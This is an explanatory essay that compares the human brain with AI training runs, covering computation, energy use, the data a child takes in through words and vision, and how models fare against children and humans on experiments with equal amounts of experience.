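| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Total by age 18 (FLOP) | Total by age 32 (FLOP) | First run above the age-18 total | First run above the age-32 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5.7 × 10^21 | 10^22 | Google's translator GNMT, September 2016 | Nvidia's Megatron-LM, September 2019 |
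| 10^14 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 10^23 | DeepMind's AlphaStar, October 2019 | AlphaStar |
| 10^15 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 10^24 | Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 | Google's PaLM, April 2022 |
| 10^16 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 10^25 | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 |
| 10^17 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Grok 3, February 2025 | Grok 3 |
| 10^21 | 5.7 × 10^29 | 10^30 | None | None |

The dates for 10^15 are slightly uncertain. Epoch lists Google's FLAN at 2 × 10^24 FLOP in September 2021, which would make it the first model to pass both totals. But Epoch lists LaMDA, a closely related model, at less than a fifth of that, so the table leaves FLAN out.

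The largest known training runs therefore used more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime, throughout the range that Carlsmith got by counting synapses and spikes. But at 10^21 FLOP/s, one of the highest estimates, a 32-year-old's brain has done a thousand times as much computation as GPT-6 Astra's training. A run of 10^27 FLOP equals 32 years of a brain working at 10^18 FLOP/s. That rate is about the highest that Schons reports for current brain simulations, so the person has done more computation than the training run only if matching a brain takes more computation than those simulations use.

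Converting training runs into brain time shows how much depends on the rate:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | At 10^13 FLOP/s | At 10^15 FLOP/s | At 10^17 FLOP/s | At 10^21 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 980 years | 10 years | 5 weeks | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67,000 years | 670 years | 7 years | 6 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.6 million years | 16,000 years | 160 years | 6 days |
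| GPT-6 Astra | About 10^27 | 3.2 million years | 32,000 years | 320 years | 12 days |

A brain that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s reaches 10^24 FLOP at about age 32. PaLM's training used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but the model couldn't do most of what a 32-year-old can. If the estimate for the brain is about right, the training methods of 2022 achieved much less with each operation than a brain does, though the brain also benefits from its innate prior.

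At fivefold growth a year, a run of 10^30 FLOP is a little over four years away, but it will probably take longer. Part of the growth came from longer training, with the length of the leading runs increasing about 1.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. It also calculated that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Runs would reach that length around 2027. If they then stop getting longer and nothing makes up for it, growth falls to about 3.6-fold a year, and 10^30 FLOP is more than five years away. OpenAI's runs grew at about that pace between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra. Both projections assume that someone will pay for a run a thousand times larger than today's.

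### What the two totals leave out

It is unclear which hours of a life count as training. Leaving out eight hours of sleep a night lowers the 18-year total by a third, to 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP at the middle rate, but there is a good case for including sleep because neurons keep firing and it seems to help consolidate memories. Stopping at age five, when a child can already talk and recognise most everyday objects, gives 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and continuing to 80 gives 2.5 × 10^24. The right age depends on the ability in question: five may be enough for ordinary conversation, while a surgeon needs about thirty years. Counting 80 years instead of five raises the total only 16-fold, whereas the lowest and highest rates differ 10,000-fold.

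A brain runs and learns at once, and separating the two is artificial because neither a brain nor a language model can work out how to change a connection without first running. Counting only the operations that adjust connections would keep about 30% of the brain's total, on the middle version of Carlsmith's count, and two thirds of a language model's, the share that goes to the backward pass. This would roughly double the ratio of the model's computation to the brain's.

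The comparison could instead count the model's later use as well as its training. Processing about 47 trillion tokens for users would take Llama 3 405B as much computation as its training did, and a popular model can process that many. Some training already resembles a brain's mixture of acting and learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a training program strengthens whatever led to success, so the attempts use much of the computation.

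Large language models are also trained on far more subjects than any person studies. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, Grok 4's training used as much computation as 500 lifetimes of 32 years. That seems less wasteful for a model trained on medicine, law and chemistry in dozens of languages than for one that only matches a single graduate. But dividing the total by the number of professions would overstate the model's efficiency, because 500 specialists share most of what they know, and each has also learned physical skills such as cooking and crossing a busy road.

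A system that learns only one thing can need much less computation. Epoch estimates that training the version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. That is about a fifth of what Lee's brain had done by then, even if it ran at only 10^13 FLOP/s. Lee had learned a great deal besides Go. On the other hand, a fair count of the computation needed to produce a human champion might include the thousands of children who trained seriously and never became champions.

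The comparison also depends on how many copies of a model are made. Every new doctor has to learn medicine from the beginning, whereas a company can copy a trained model's weights in minutes. A training run of 10^27 FLOP divided among a million copies comes to 10^21 FLOP each, less than the lowest estimate for an 18-year-old. At the middle rate, the training compute per copy falls below an 18-year-old's total with about 1,800 copies.

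Training figures leave out the experiments that come before the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6% of this went to the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for things like trial runs, synthetic training data and models that never came out. Final runs made up 22.6% of this kind of spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies.

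If OpenAI's share still held and each dollar bought the same amount of computation, a final run of 10^27 FLOP would imply a total of about 10^28 FLOP. The true total is probably lower, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Much of this work also benefits later models, so counting all of it toward one model would be unfair. A person's lifetime total similarly leaves out the evolutionary search that produced a brain that can learn.

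### Whether learning in parallel changes the total

A single machine working at 10^15 FLOP/s would take 32,000 years to train GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI needed far less time because its chips could process different pieces of text simultaneously. Groups of chips start with identical weights, and each group uses its share of a batch to calculate how the weights should change. The training program then averages the results and updates the weights once per batch. Training Llama 3 405B on 15 trillion tokens would take just under a million updates with batches of 16 million tokens. An 18-year-old has lived for 570 million seconds, so the model may well learn in fewer successive steps than the person.

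Working in parallel doesn't by itself change the amount of computation, since the rule for training compute has no term for batch size. But large batches can increase the number of tokens a model needs. The model processes every example in a batch with the same weights, so what it learns from one example can't help it learn from the others in that batch. Adding examples to a small batch gives a much better estimate of how the weights should change, but once that estimate is good, more examples improve it little.

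Kaplan and colleagues described the trade-off for a model that has to reach a given error:

(updates ÷ fewest possible updates − 1) × (tokens ÷ fewest possible tokens − 1) = 1

A common compromise is to use twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of tokens. Smaller batches could then save at most half the tokens, and the run would take far longer. Very large batches reduce the number of updates but require much more computation. In 2021, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained an image classifier using all 50,000 training images for every update. The classifier needed 3,000 updates instead of the usual 117,000, but it had to process about ten times as many images. In a well-planned run, parallel training therefore mainly saves calendar time. It might double the total computation, which explains very little of the gap between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

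Nobody can train a person in parallel this way. If ten identical copies of a child spent a year apart, one learning to swim and another learning French, nobody could merge their synapses into one child who could do both. That isn't evidence that the brain's learning rule only works in series, because animals have never been able to split and merge, however useful it would have been. Some learning does have to happen in order, since a pupil needs multiplication before algebra, and a model practising a hard task learns little until it sometimes succeeds. Nobody knows how far parallel learning could shorten the thirty years for a machine that learned the way a brain does.

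### Energy

A brain running on 20 watts uses 3.2 megawatt-hours in 18 years, roughly what an American home uses in four months. Developers rarely publish the equivalent for a large model, but the hardware allows an estimate. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the servers, networking and cooling roughly doubles that. Values in the middle of both ranges give:

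63,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts × 2,900 hours ≈ 260,000 megawatt-hours

The training run uses about 80,000 times as much energy as a brain uses by age 18. The ratio is about 40,000 at the low ends of both ranges and about 175,000 at the high ends. A brain also needs a body, and an adult's whole body uses five times as much energy as the brain alone. Even counting the whole body, the training run uses at least 16,000 times as much energy on the middle estimate.

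Training used 80,000 times as much energy as the brain partly because the model did more computation. If GPT-4.5 took 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is Epoch's higher figure, and the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, training took 370 times as many operations as the brain and used 220 times as much energy per operation. If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, training used only about twice as much energy per operation, and nearly all of the gap comes from the number of operations. At 10^17 FLOP/s, training used 22,000 times as much energy per operation. Claims that the brain is vastly more efficient than a computer therefore depend on an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, even when they are stated only in watts.

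The power used for training has grown more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes this to a 12-fold improvement in hardware efficiency over ten years, an 8-fold gain from less precise number formats, and runs that last 4 times as long. Longer runs spread the same work over more days, which lowers the power but not the energy. The other two improvements together cut the energy per FLOP by a factor of about 96, or about 1.6 per year. Training compute grew faster than that, so the energy for a leading run has nearly tripled each year.

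At GPT-4.5's energy per FLOP, a computer running a trained model at 10^15 FLOP/s would draw about 4.5 kilowatts. That is more than 200 times as much power as a brain uses, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost 45 cents an hour, far less than a typical hourly wage.

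## How much data a person takes in

Counting the words a child hears takes little more than a recorder, so it is easier than estimating how much a brain computes, which requires a theory of what neurons do. The signals from a child's senses are harder to count than words, and including them can make the total larger than a model's entire training text.

### Words

In all-day recordings analysed by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017), children aged two months to four years heard a few million words a year from adults. At four million a year, a child has heard 10 million words by the age of two and a half and about 50 million by twelve. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, put the total for early development at 10 million to 100 million words, compared with 1 trillion to 10 trillion for modern language models. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, gives the same range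 for all the years up to adolescence, so the range is only a rough guide. Complete records of what a child hears are rare. CHILDES, an archive of transcripts of conversations with children from many families, holds about 29 million words of English, roughly what one child hears in seven years.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) assumed a higher rate of 2,000 words an hour, including words read. That equals twelve and a half minutes of speech in every waking hour, at an ordinary 160 words a minute. Gilkerson's recordings suggest fewer than 1,000 words an hour for small children, but school and reading could make up the difference later. An 18-year-old has been awake for about 100,000 hours, which gives 200 million words at Patel's rate. Patel gives the total as about 200 million tokens, but at three quarters of a word per token, 200 million words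 is closer to 270 million tokens.

Patel compares this with the "10s to 100s of trillions" of tokens used to train leading models, and calls the gap close to a million-fold. Dividing by 200 million gives:

| Training data | Tokens | Ratio to a person's 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 15 trillion | 75,000 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 180,000 |
| Largest models of 2026 (estimate) | 160 trillion | 800,000 |

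The last row uses the earlier estimate of 1.3 trillion active parameters, with 120 tokens per parameter. So the gap is about 1,000,000-fold for the largest models and around 100,000-fold for the open models whose developers have published their token counts.

No plausible correction to the word count would close this gap. Someone who listened to speech for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 18, without a pause, would hear a billion words. Llama 3 405B was trained on about 11,000 times as many. The ratio may not mean much, however. Saldaña Ulloa considers such comparisons accurate only to an order of magnitude, because web pages are unlike the speech that adults address to children, and because children learn words while also looking at things, handling them and getting answers.

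### What the eyes send to the brain

Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a well-known case for counting the senses in a 2024 lecture at Harvard. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10^7 seconds. LeCun assumed that the two optic nerves have two million fibres between them and that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second:

2 × 10^6 fibres × 10 bytes per second × 5.8 × 10^7 seconds = 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

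A model trained on 10^13 tokens, at 2 bytes per token, takes in 2 × 10^13 bytes. By this count, the four-year-old has taken in nearly 60 times as much data.

The number of fibres is about right, but 10 bytes (80 bits) per second is probably far too much for each one. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured the rate in guinea pigs. They recorded from ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, while showing the retina films that imitated natural movement, such as an object crossing the scene or the eye jumping from one point to another. They showed each 20- to 27-second film 60 to 100 times. A cell's firing varies during a film partly because the picture changes and partly at random. Differences between showings of the same film must be random, so subtracting the random variation from the total leaves the information about the picture.

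Cells of each type averaged between 6 and 13 bits per second. Koch and colleagues multiplied these rates by the number of cells of each type and got about 875,000 bits per second for the guinea pig's 100,000 fibres. A human eye has about ten times as many fibres, so it would send roughly 10 million bits per second, which the team compared to an Ethernet connection.

That estimate treats every cell as independent. Neighbouring cells often respond to overlapping parts of the picture, so some of the information is duplicated and the true total is lower. The rate per cell seems reasonable, at least for small mammals. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a median of 7.5 bits per second in awake mice, compared with 6.2 in retinas removed from the body.

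The rate also depends on the type of cell and the picture. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists rates from about 2 bits per second, for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots, to 21 bits per second, for one group of guinea-pig cells.

The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so doubling the total for the second eye is too generous. Adding 20% instead, which is a guess, gives 1.2 × 10^7 bits per second for both eyes. LeCun's four-year-old then has only about 4 times as much data as the model instead of nearly 60. A twelve-year-old has been awake for about 2 × 10^8 seconds:

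1.2 × 10^7 bits per second × 2 × 10^8 seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens, slightly more than Alibaba used for Qwen3, holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits, assuming about four characters per token and one bit per character after compression. The child's eyes have sent the brain 15 times as much. But the child has taken in only 100 million words, about a 300,000th of the number in the corpus.

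The ratio of a child's data to a model's depends on the model. It falls to about 4 for a model trained on 160 trillion tokens. Many leading models also train on images and video, which a fair comparison with a sighted child would have to include.

### Raw, compressed and useful bits

A file's raw size is the space it takes up in storage. Its compressed size is the space it needs after removing whatever could be predicted from the rest. A token from a vocabulary of 65,000 takes 16 bits raw but only about 4 after compression. Measuring the text corpus in raw bits would therefore reduce the ratio of the child's data to the corpus from 15 to about 4.

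The figure for the eyes is only partly compressed. It leaves out random firing, and the retina has already discarded much of what its light detectors pick up. But a child who sits in the same classroom all year sees nearly the same thing every morning. Films of less than half a minute are too short to measure how much of a year's input is repetition, and nobody knows how far twelve years of visual input would compress.

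The total also depends on where along the visual pathway it is measured. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) starts with the cones, the cells that detect light in daytime. Each can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million in an eye can transmit about 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second. *The restless brain* gives 10^10 bits per second arriving at the retina, 10^6 leaving it, and 10^4 reaching the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal. The table applies each rate to the time a twelve-year-old has spent awake.

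| Where the bits are counted | Bits per second | Total by age 12 (bits) | Compared with 40 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving at the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10^10 | 2 × 10^18 | 12,500 times as much |
| Cones of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 × 10^9 | 3.2 × 10^17 | 2,000 times as much |
| Optic nerves (LeCun) | 1.6 × 10^8 | 3.2 × 10^16 | 200 times as much |
| Optic nerves (from Koch and colleagues' rate) | 1.2 × 10^7 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 15 times as much |
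| Leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10^6 | 2 × 10^14 | About the same |
| Reaching the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10^4 | 2 × 10^12 | One 80th |

The same childhood can count as thousands of times more data than a model gets, or much less, depending on how sensory input is converted to tokens. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory data by adulthood, far less than models get. A hundred billion tokens over 100,000 waking hours is about 280 per second, roughly what some AI models use to represent a single picture. Koch's measurements give 3 million tokens per second, at 4 bits per token. This 10,000-fold difference accounts for most of the disagreement over whether people or models get more data.

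Learning depends on the number of useful bits, meaning those that change what the learner can do afterwards. This number varies with the learner as well as the data. A page of Chinese has the same compressed size for everyone, but someone who can't read Chinese learns almost nothing from it.

Zheng and Meister argue that even a lot of visual experience can yield very few useful bits of information. In one experiment they cite, researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, so the animals saw only lines within about 20 degrees of vertical. The wiring of the kittens' visual cortex changed somewhat. If their brains had learned this narrower range perfectly, 40 degrees instead of the full 180, they would have gained log2(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. The same range applies across the whole field of view, so the brain doesn't need to learn it again for each point.

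The kitten argument works for simple regularities such as the angles of lines, but telling a dog from a fox takes much more knowledge. Artificial networks that recognise everyday objects have millions of trained weights, so a child's visual learning probably amounts to far more than a few bits, though still a tiny fraction of 10^15.

### Ten bits per second

People take in far more information through their senses than they express in their behaviour. Zheng and Meister compared roughly 10^9 bits per second of sensory input with about 10 bits per second of behaviour, a ratio of 100 million that they say remains largely unexplained. They estimated the behavioural rate from the number of different actions a person could have chosen and the time the choice took. For example, an expert typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters per second, which is 10 bits per second at one bit per character.

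Tasks without much movement give similar results. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record-holder memorised an arrangement in about 5.5 seconds before solving the cube blindfolded, a rate of 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Some activities are faster, such as reading, at 28 to 45 bits per second, so 10 bits per second is a typical value, not a strict limit.

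The measure leaves out most of what the body does. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder doesn't. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube requires precise finger control and constant correction by touch, but only the decision about which face to turn adds to the total. Jiang also notes that these measurements can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain.

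Zheng and Meister calculate that if people could learn no faster than 10 bits per second, someone who learned at that rate for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. A twelve-year-old who had been awake for 2 × 10^8 seconds would have absorbed at most 2 × 10^9 bits. A hundred million words of five characters each, at one bit per character, come to 5 × 10^8 bits, a quarter of that. On this view, counting words isn't a bad way to measure a child's data, and the text corpus is 80,000 times larger than everything the child has absorbed.

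Other neuroscientists object to the figure of 10 bits per second. Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, though. In 2025 Sauerbrei and J. Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (cited in Cook, 2026, *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*).

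Sauerbrei's objection matters here because children learn to walk largely through signals that the 10-bit figure omits. The earlier figure of up to 8 × 10^9 bits for a robot-control program is four times what a person could take in by age twelve at 10 bits per second. People may need fewer bits to store the same skills, but a limit based on typing and card games can't show how much they learn from moving around.

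### Learning without sight or hearing

Blind and deaf people take in much less sensory data than others. Patel points out that they lack abilities tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He cites no study, but blind people work as lawyers, programmers and mathematicians, so the broad claim is hard to dispute. It suggests that the huge volume of sensory data is not what makes people intelligent.

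Blindness removes most of the bits in the calculation for a twelve-year-old. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, while each auditory nerve has only about 30,000. At 10 bits per second per fibre, hearing would supply 1.2 × 10^14 bits by the age of twelve, a twentieth of what sight does. Auditory fibres may carry more, since Koch and colleagues mention frog auditory fibres that use their capacity about three times as efficiently as the guinea pig's optic fibres. Tripling hearing's total would still bring it to only about 15% of sight's. Someone born blind therefore seems to reach normal intelligence without the data that gave the sighted child 15 times as many bits as the text corpus.

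The evidence from deafness is less clear. Patel argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. That may be true of some, but sign languages are complete languages, and a deaf child in a family of fluent signers can get plenty of conversation. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and those who get no language they can follow in their early years often have lasting difficulty with grammar. So children need enough language at the right age, whether it is spoken or signed.

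Deafblind people provide a harder test of how much sensory data a person needs to learn. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and had almost no language until she was nearly seven, when her teacher began spelling words into her hand. She later earned a university degree and wrote several books. Her case shows how much a person can learn through touch, although she could see and hear before her illness. People who are deafblind from birth would be better evidence, but many have genetic conditions or had infections before birth that also affect the brain. If one of them learns slowly, it is hard to tell whether missing data is the reason.

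A deafblind person could also miss nearly all the bits in LeCun's calculation and still get a normal number of words. At an illustrative rate of one word per second, reading braille or having words spelled into the hand for four hours a day would provide nearly 80 million words in 15 years, which is within the usual range for a hearing child.

Sensory experience may still be important. The senses overlap, so a blind child can learn the shape of a cup by holding it, and a deaf child can see that it has broken. Losing one sense may therefore remove a large share of the raw bits but very few of the useful ones. Even a deafblind child can feel weight, warmth and texture, and can notice what happens when she pushes something. A language model trained only on text has no sensory experience, and no group of people lacks every sense, so there is no equivalent human group to compare it with.

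Children also choose much of their experience, which can reduce the amount of data they need. In the game of Twenty Questions, which Zheng and Meister use to illustrate the speed of thought, each well-chosen question halves the remaining possibilities, so 20 answers can pick out one item from a million. Guessing the items one by one would take about 500,000 guesses on average. A child who asks what a word means, or drops a toy to see if it bounces, is choosing questions in a similar way. The gain must be smaller than in the game, because a child rarely knows which question would halve the possibilities. Nobody has measured how much this kind of choice reduces the data a person needs.

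## People and models compared on equal experience

A model trained on 36 trillion tokens holds far more facts than a twelve-year-old, so the ratio of its data to hers doesn't show how much each needs to reach the same level. A better way to measure sample efficiency (how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance) is to give a model about as much experience as a person has had and then test both. Researchers have tried this with language, vision and video games.

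### Language on a child's budget

Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on roughly the number of words a child hears. The 2026 challenge has one English track limited to 10 million words, another limited to 100 million, and a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Contestants can build their own training text or use the organisers' mixture of speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles.

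Much of the testing uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best-known set, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best BLiMP scores of 81% for models trained on 10 million words and 86% for models trained on 100 million. Individual adults agree with the official answers close to 90% of the time. So a model can learn most of this grammar from as many words as a child hears.

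The word limit is looser than it seems, because a model can read the same text many times. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) introduced a cap of ten passes, partly because no child hears the same sentence dozens or hundreds of times. Ten passes through 100 million words still add up to a billion words, far more than a child hears. The organisers had earlier defended unlimited passes by arguing that people also learn from remembered speech, but Bazin and colleagues point out that the organisers gave no evidence for this.

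Models do much worse on tests that need more than grammar. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026. They scored between 36 and 41% on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would give 37.5%, and between 17 and 29% on a test of tracking objects as they move between containers. The 2025 version of the second test offered five answers, so guessing would give about 20%. If a text mentions that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, a model can often predict the next word from the familiar link between keys and drawers, so training does little to teach it to follow the move.

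An AI system called Qiushi Engine, which did its own research from reading the literature to running the experiments, produced the top entry on that list. The entry scored 42.25 overall, against 41.80 for the best rival. The score averages nine tests with different scales, so it isn't the percentage of English the model has learned.

More text helps less than one might hope. In the 100-million-word track, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 59.5% on a test of basic world knowledge, where guessing should give 50%. That was the highest score on the leaderboard at the time. Every sentence is an example of grammar, but people seldom write down basic facts such as that wet soap is slippery. In the 2025 contest, no entry in this track beat the previous year's winner, and Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between an entry's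 training compute and its score.

### Rare rules and real families

Some grammatical rules are much harder to learn from examples. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence for certain rules to learn them without innate knowledge of language, an idea known as the poverty of the stimulus. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested models on four such rules. One of them, binding, determines whom a word like "herself" refers to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", "herself" must refer to the girl. Changing it to "himself" makes the sentence ungrammatical, even though the sentence mentions a boy. By the team's count, fewer than one sentence in a thousand contains evidence of which rule is right.

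Under another rule, a speaker turns "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question by moving "will" to the front, even though "did" comes earlier in the sentence. The table compares the team's transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with results from older studies of children.

| | Models, 10 million words | Models, 50 million | Models, 100 million | Younger children | Older children |
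|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 53% | 65% | 73% | 58% (age 4 to 4½) | 89% (age 6 to 6½) |
| Questions | 56% | 54% | 52% | 38% (about 3 to 4½) | 80% (about 4½ to 6) |

The paper describes the models as matching four-year-olds on binding, but only in the sense that both do better than chance. It also describes the models as levelling off near 75%, though the table doesn't clearly show this, since the binding score rises with every increase in data. The original GPT-2 is better evidence of levelling off. It has the same design, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text, but it still scores only 78%. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scores above 90% on every part of the benchmark.

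These percentages aren't directly comparable because the children acted out sentences or produced their own, while the models only had to give one sentence of a pair a higher probability. The rate of improvement is more informative. A child who hears 4 million words a year hears about 8 million between the ages of four and six, and in that time goes from barely above chance to nearly adult performance on binding. The models gained only 20 percentage points from 90 million extra words.

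Yang, Bisazza and their colleagues also removed every sentence that directly demonstrated the rules, and the models still did better than chance. They conclude that innate grammar isn't the only possible way to acquire such rules. Bazin and colleagues reply that this doesn't refute Chomsky, because no model has matched human performance after training on only as much language as a child receives. The two positions are compatible because ordinary text contains indirect evidence for these rules, but current models learn much less from it than children do.

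Researchers also disagree about what a realistic training text is. According to Bazin and colleagues, one winning BabyLM entry used no speech addressed to children, and varying the share of such speech has not consistently changed scores. Feng and colleagues used recordings from 20 English-speaking families whose young children wore cameras. They trained a separate model on each family's conversations, then another on all of them together. On a grammar test with simple vocabulary, the GPT-2 models trained on one family averaged 55%, and the one trained on all 2.8 million tokens scored 67%. Scores for world knowledge stayed at 50%, the same as guessing.

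Models learned more from some families' talk than from others', and the amount of talk explained only part of the difference. The mix of words and the way parents and children took turns also seemed to matter. However, the largest family's recordings came to only 725,000 tokens, about what a child hears in seven weeks, so the experiment shows what models can learn from a small sample of what each child heard.

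### Learning that speeds up

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, compared how learning changes as experience builds up. The data came from parents of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, who had repeatedly ticked off the words their child could say. Frank fitted a formula in which a child's odds of saying a given word (the chance that she says it divided by the chance that she doesn't) grow with age:

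odds ∝ age^κ

If an hour of speech taught a child the same amount at every age, κ would be 1, and a 10% increase in age would raise the odds by 10%. In the five groups of children, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3. Even when κ is 10.6, growing from 20 to 22 months multiplies the odds by 1.1^10.6, or about 2.7. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can learn "ibex" from one visit to the zoo.

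Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and measured how quickly each word became predictable. The equivalent of κ was close to 1, both when one model trained repeatedly on the same text and when separate models trained on increasingly large samples.

The contrast has more than one possible cause. Parents reported the words their children said, so the curve also reflects children getting better at speaking. A toddler's memory and processing speed improve as her brain matures, whereas a model's network stays the same size throughout training. Frank also suggests that children use the words they know to work out new ones. The study can't separate these causes because it fits a curve to existing records and doesn't change how children learn.

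Children also get responses when they speak. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had a small model write stories, which a larger one, Llama 3.1 8B, scored for readability, coherence and creativity. Training on those scores with 1 million words of input improved the stories as much as training on 410 million more words of ordinary text. However, the small model wrote 331,200 stories during this training, far more than any child does. The study also used Llama's scores both as the reward and as the measure of success, and Llama had been trained on trillions of tokens. A small model first trained on only 20 million words hardly improved.

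### Seeing what a child sees

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match about 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. When given a word and four pictures from the same child's surroundings, it chose the matching picture 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67%.

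Footage from about 1% of one child's waking hours was enough for a neural network to link some common words to objects. But the test, which the child never took, covered only 22 categories, and its pictures came from rooms in the network's training footage. With unfamiliar pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, the network scored 35%. It also received written words, while a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound.

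Emin Orhan and Lake trained networks on 200 hours of video from one child, without language or labels, then tested them on tasks such as recognising objects. The best networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Video from two other children gave similar results.

How much more video a network would need is very uncertain. In 2021 Orhan estimated that the methods of the time would need a million years or more of human-like visual experience to recognise ImageNet's objects as well as people do. In 2023 he estimated that 20,000 hours, about as long as a five-year-old has been awake, would be enough for a larger network trained on sharper images. He extrapolated this from networks trained on at most 5,000 hours. Such a large change between estimates is a good reason to distrust any fixed figure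 for how much data deep learning needs.

Feng and colleagues used recordings from BabyView, a larger project that has collected about 1,500 hours of video. In the project's first paper, in 2024, networks improved when trained on more of this video but did worse than networks trained on curated collections, particularly at vision. Adding images to text hasn't helped models learn language much either. The 2025 BabyLM contest had one entry in its track for models that learn from text and images, and it scored below both of the organisers' own models.

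### Two hours of Atari

Video games allow a closer match, because researchers can give a person and a program the same playing time. In the Atari 100k test, a program gets 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 old Atari games. The human scores come from a professional games tester who had also practised each game for about two hours.

EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns to predict what will follow each possible action. Before each move, it simulates promising actions using this learned model of the game. It also reanalyzes earlier play, using what it has learned since to find better actions. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human tester scores 1, its mean score across the 26 games was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It beat the tester in 15 of them.

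| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human tester |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

A few enormous wins account for the high average. The program does best in games that reward quick reactions with frequent points. It fails badly in games that require exploring a large area or carrying out a long plan before scoring. In nine of the games, the tester beat every learning program in the paper's comparison.

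The two hours also exclude the program's practice inside its own model of the game. People can rehearse in their heads too, but they mostly stop attending to the world while they do it, so rehearsal takes time they could spend gathering new data. Replacing real experience with computation makes sense when real experience is hard to collect, as it is for a robot. But for comparing learners, two hours of play plus a great deal of simulated practice isn't the same experience that the tester had.

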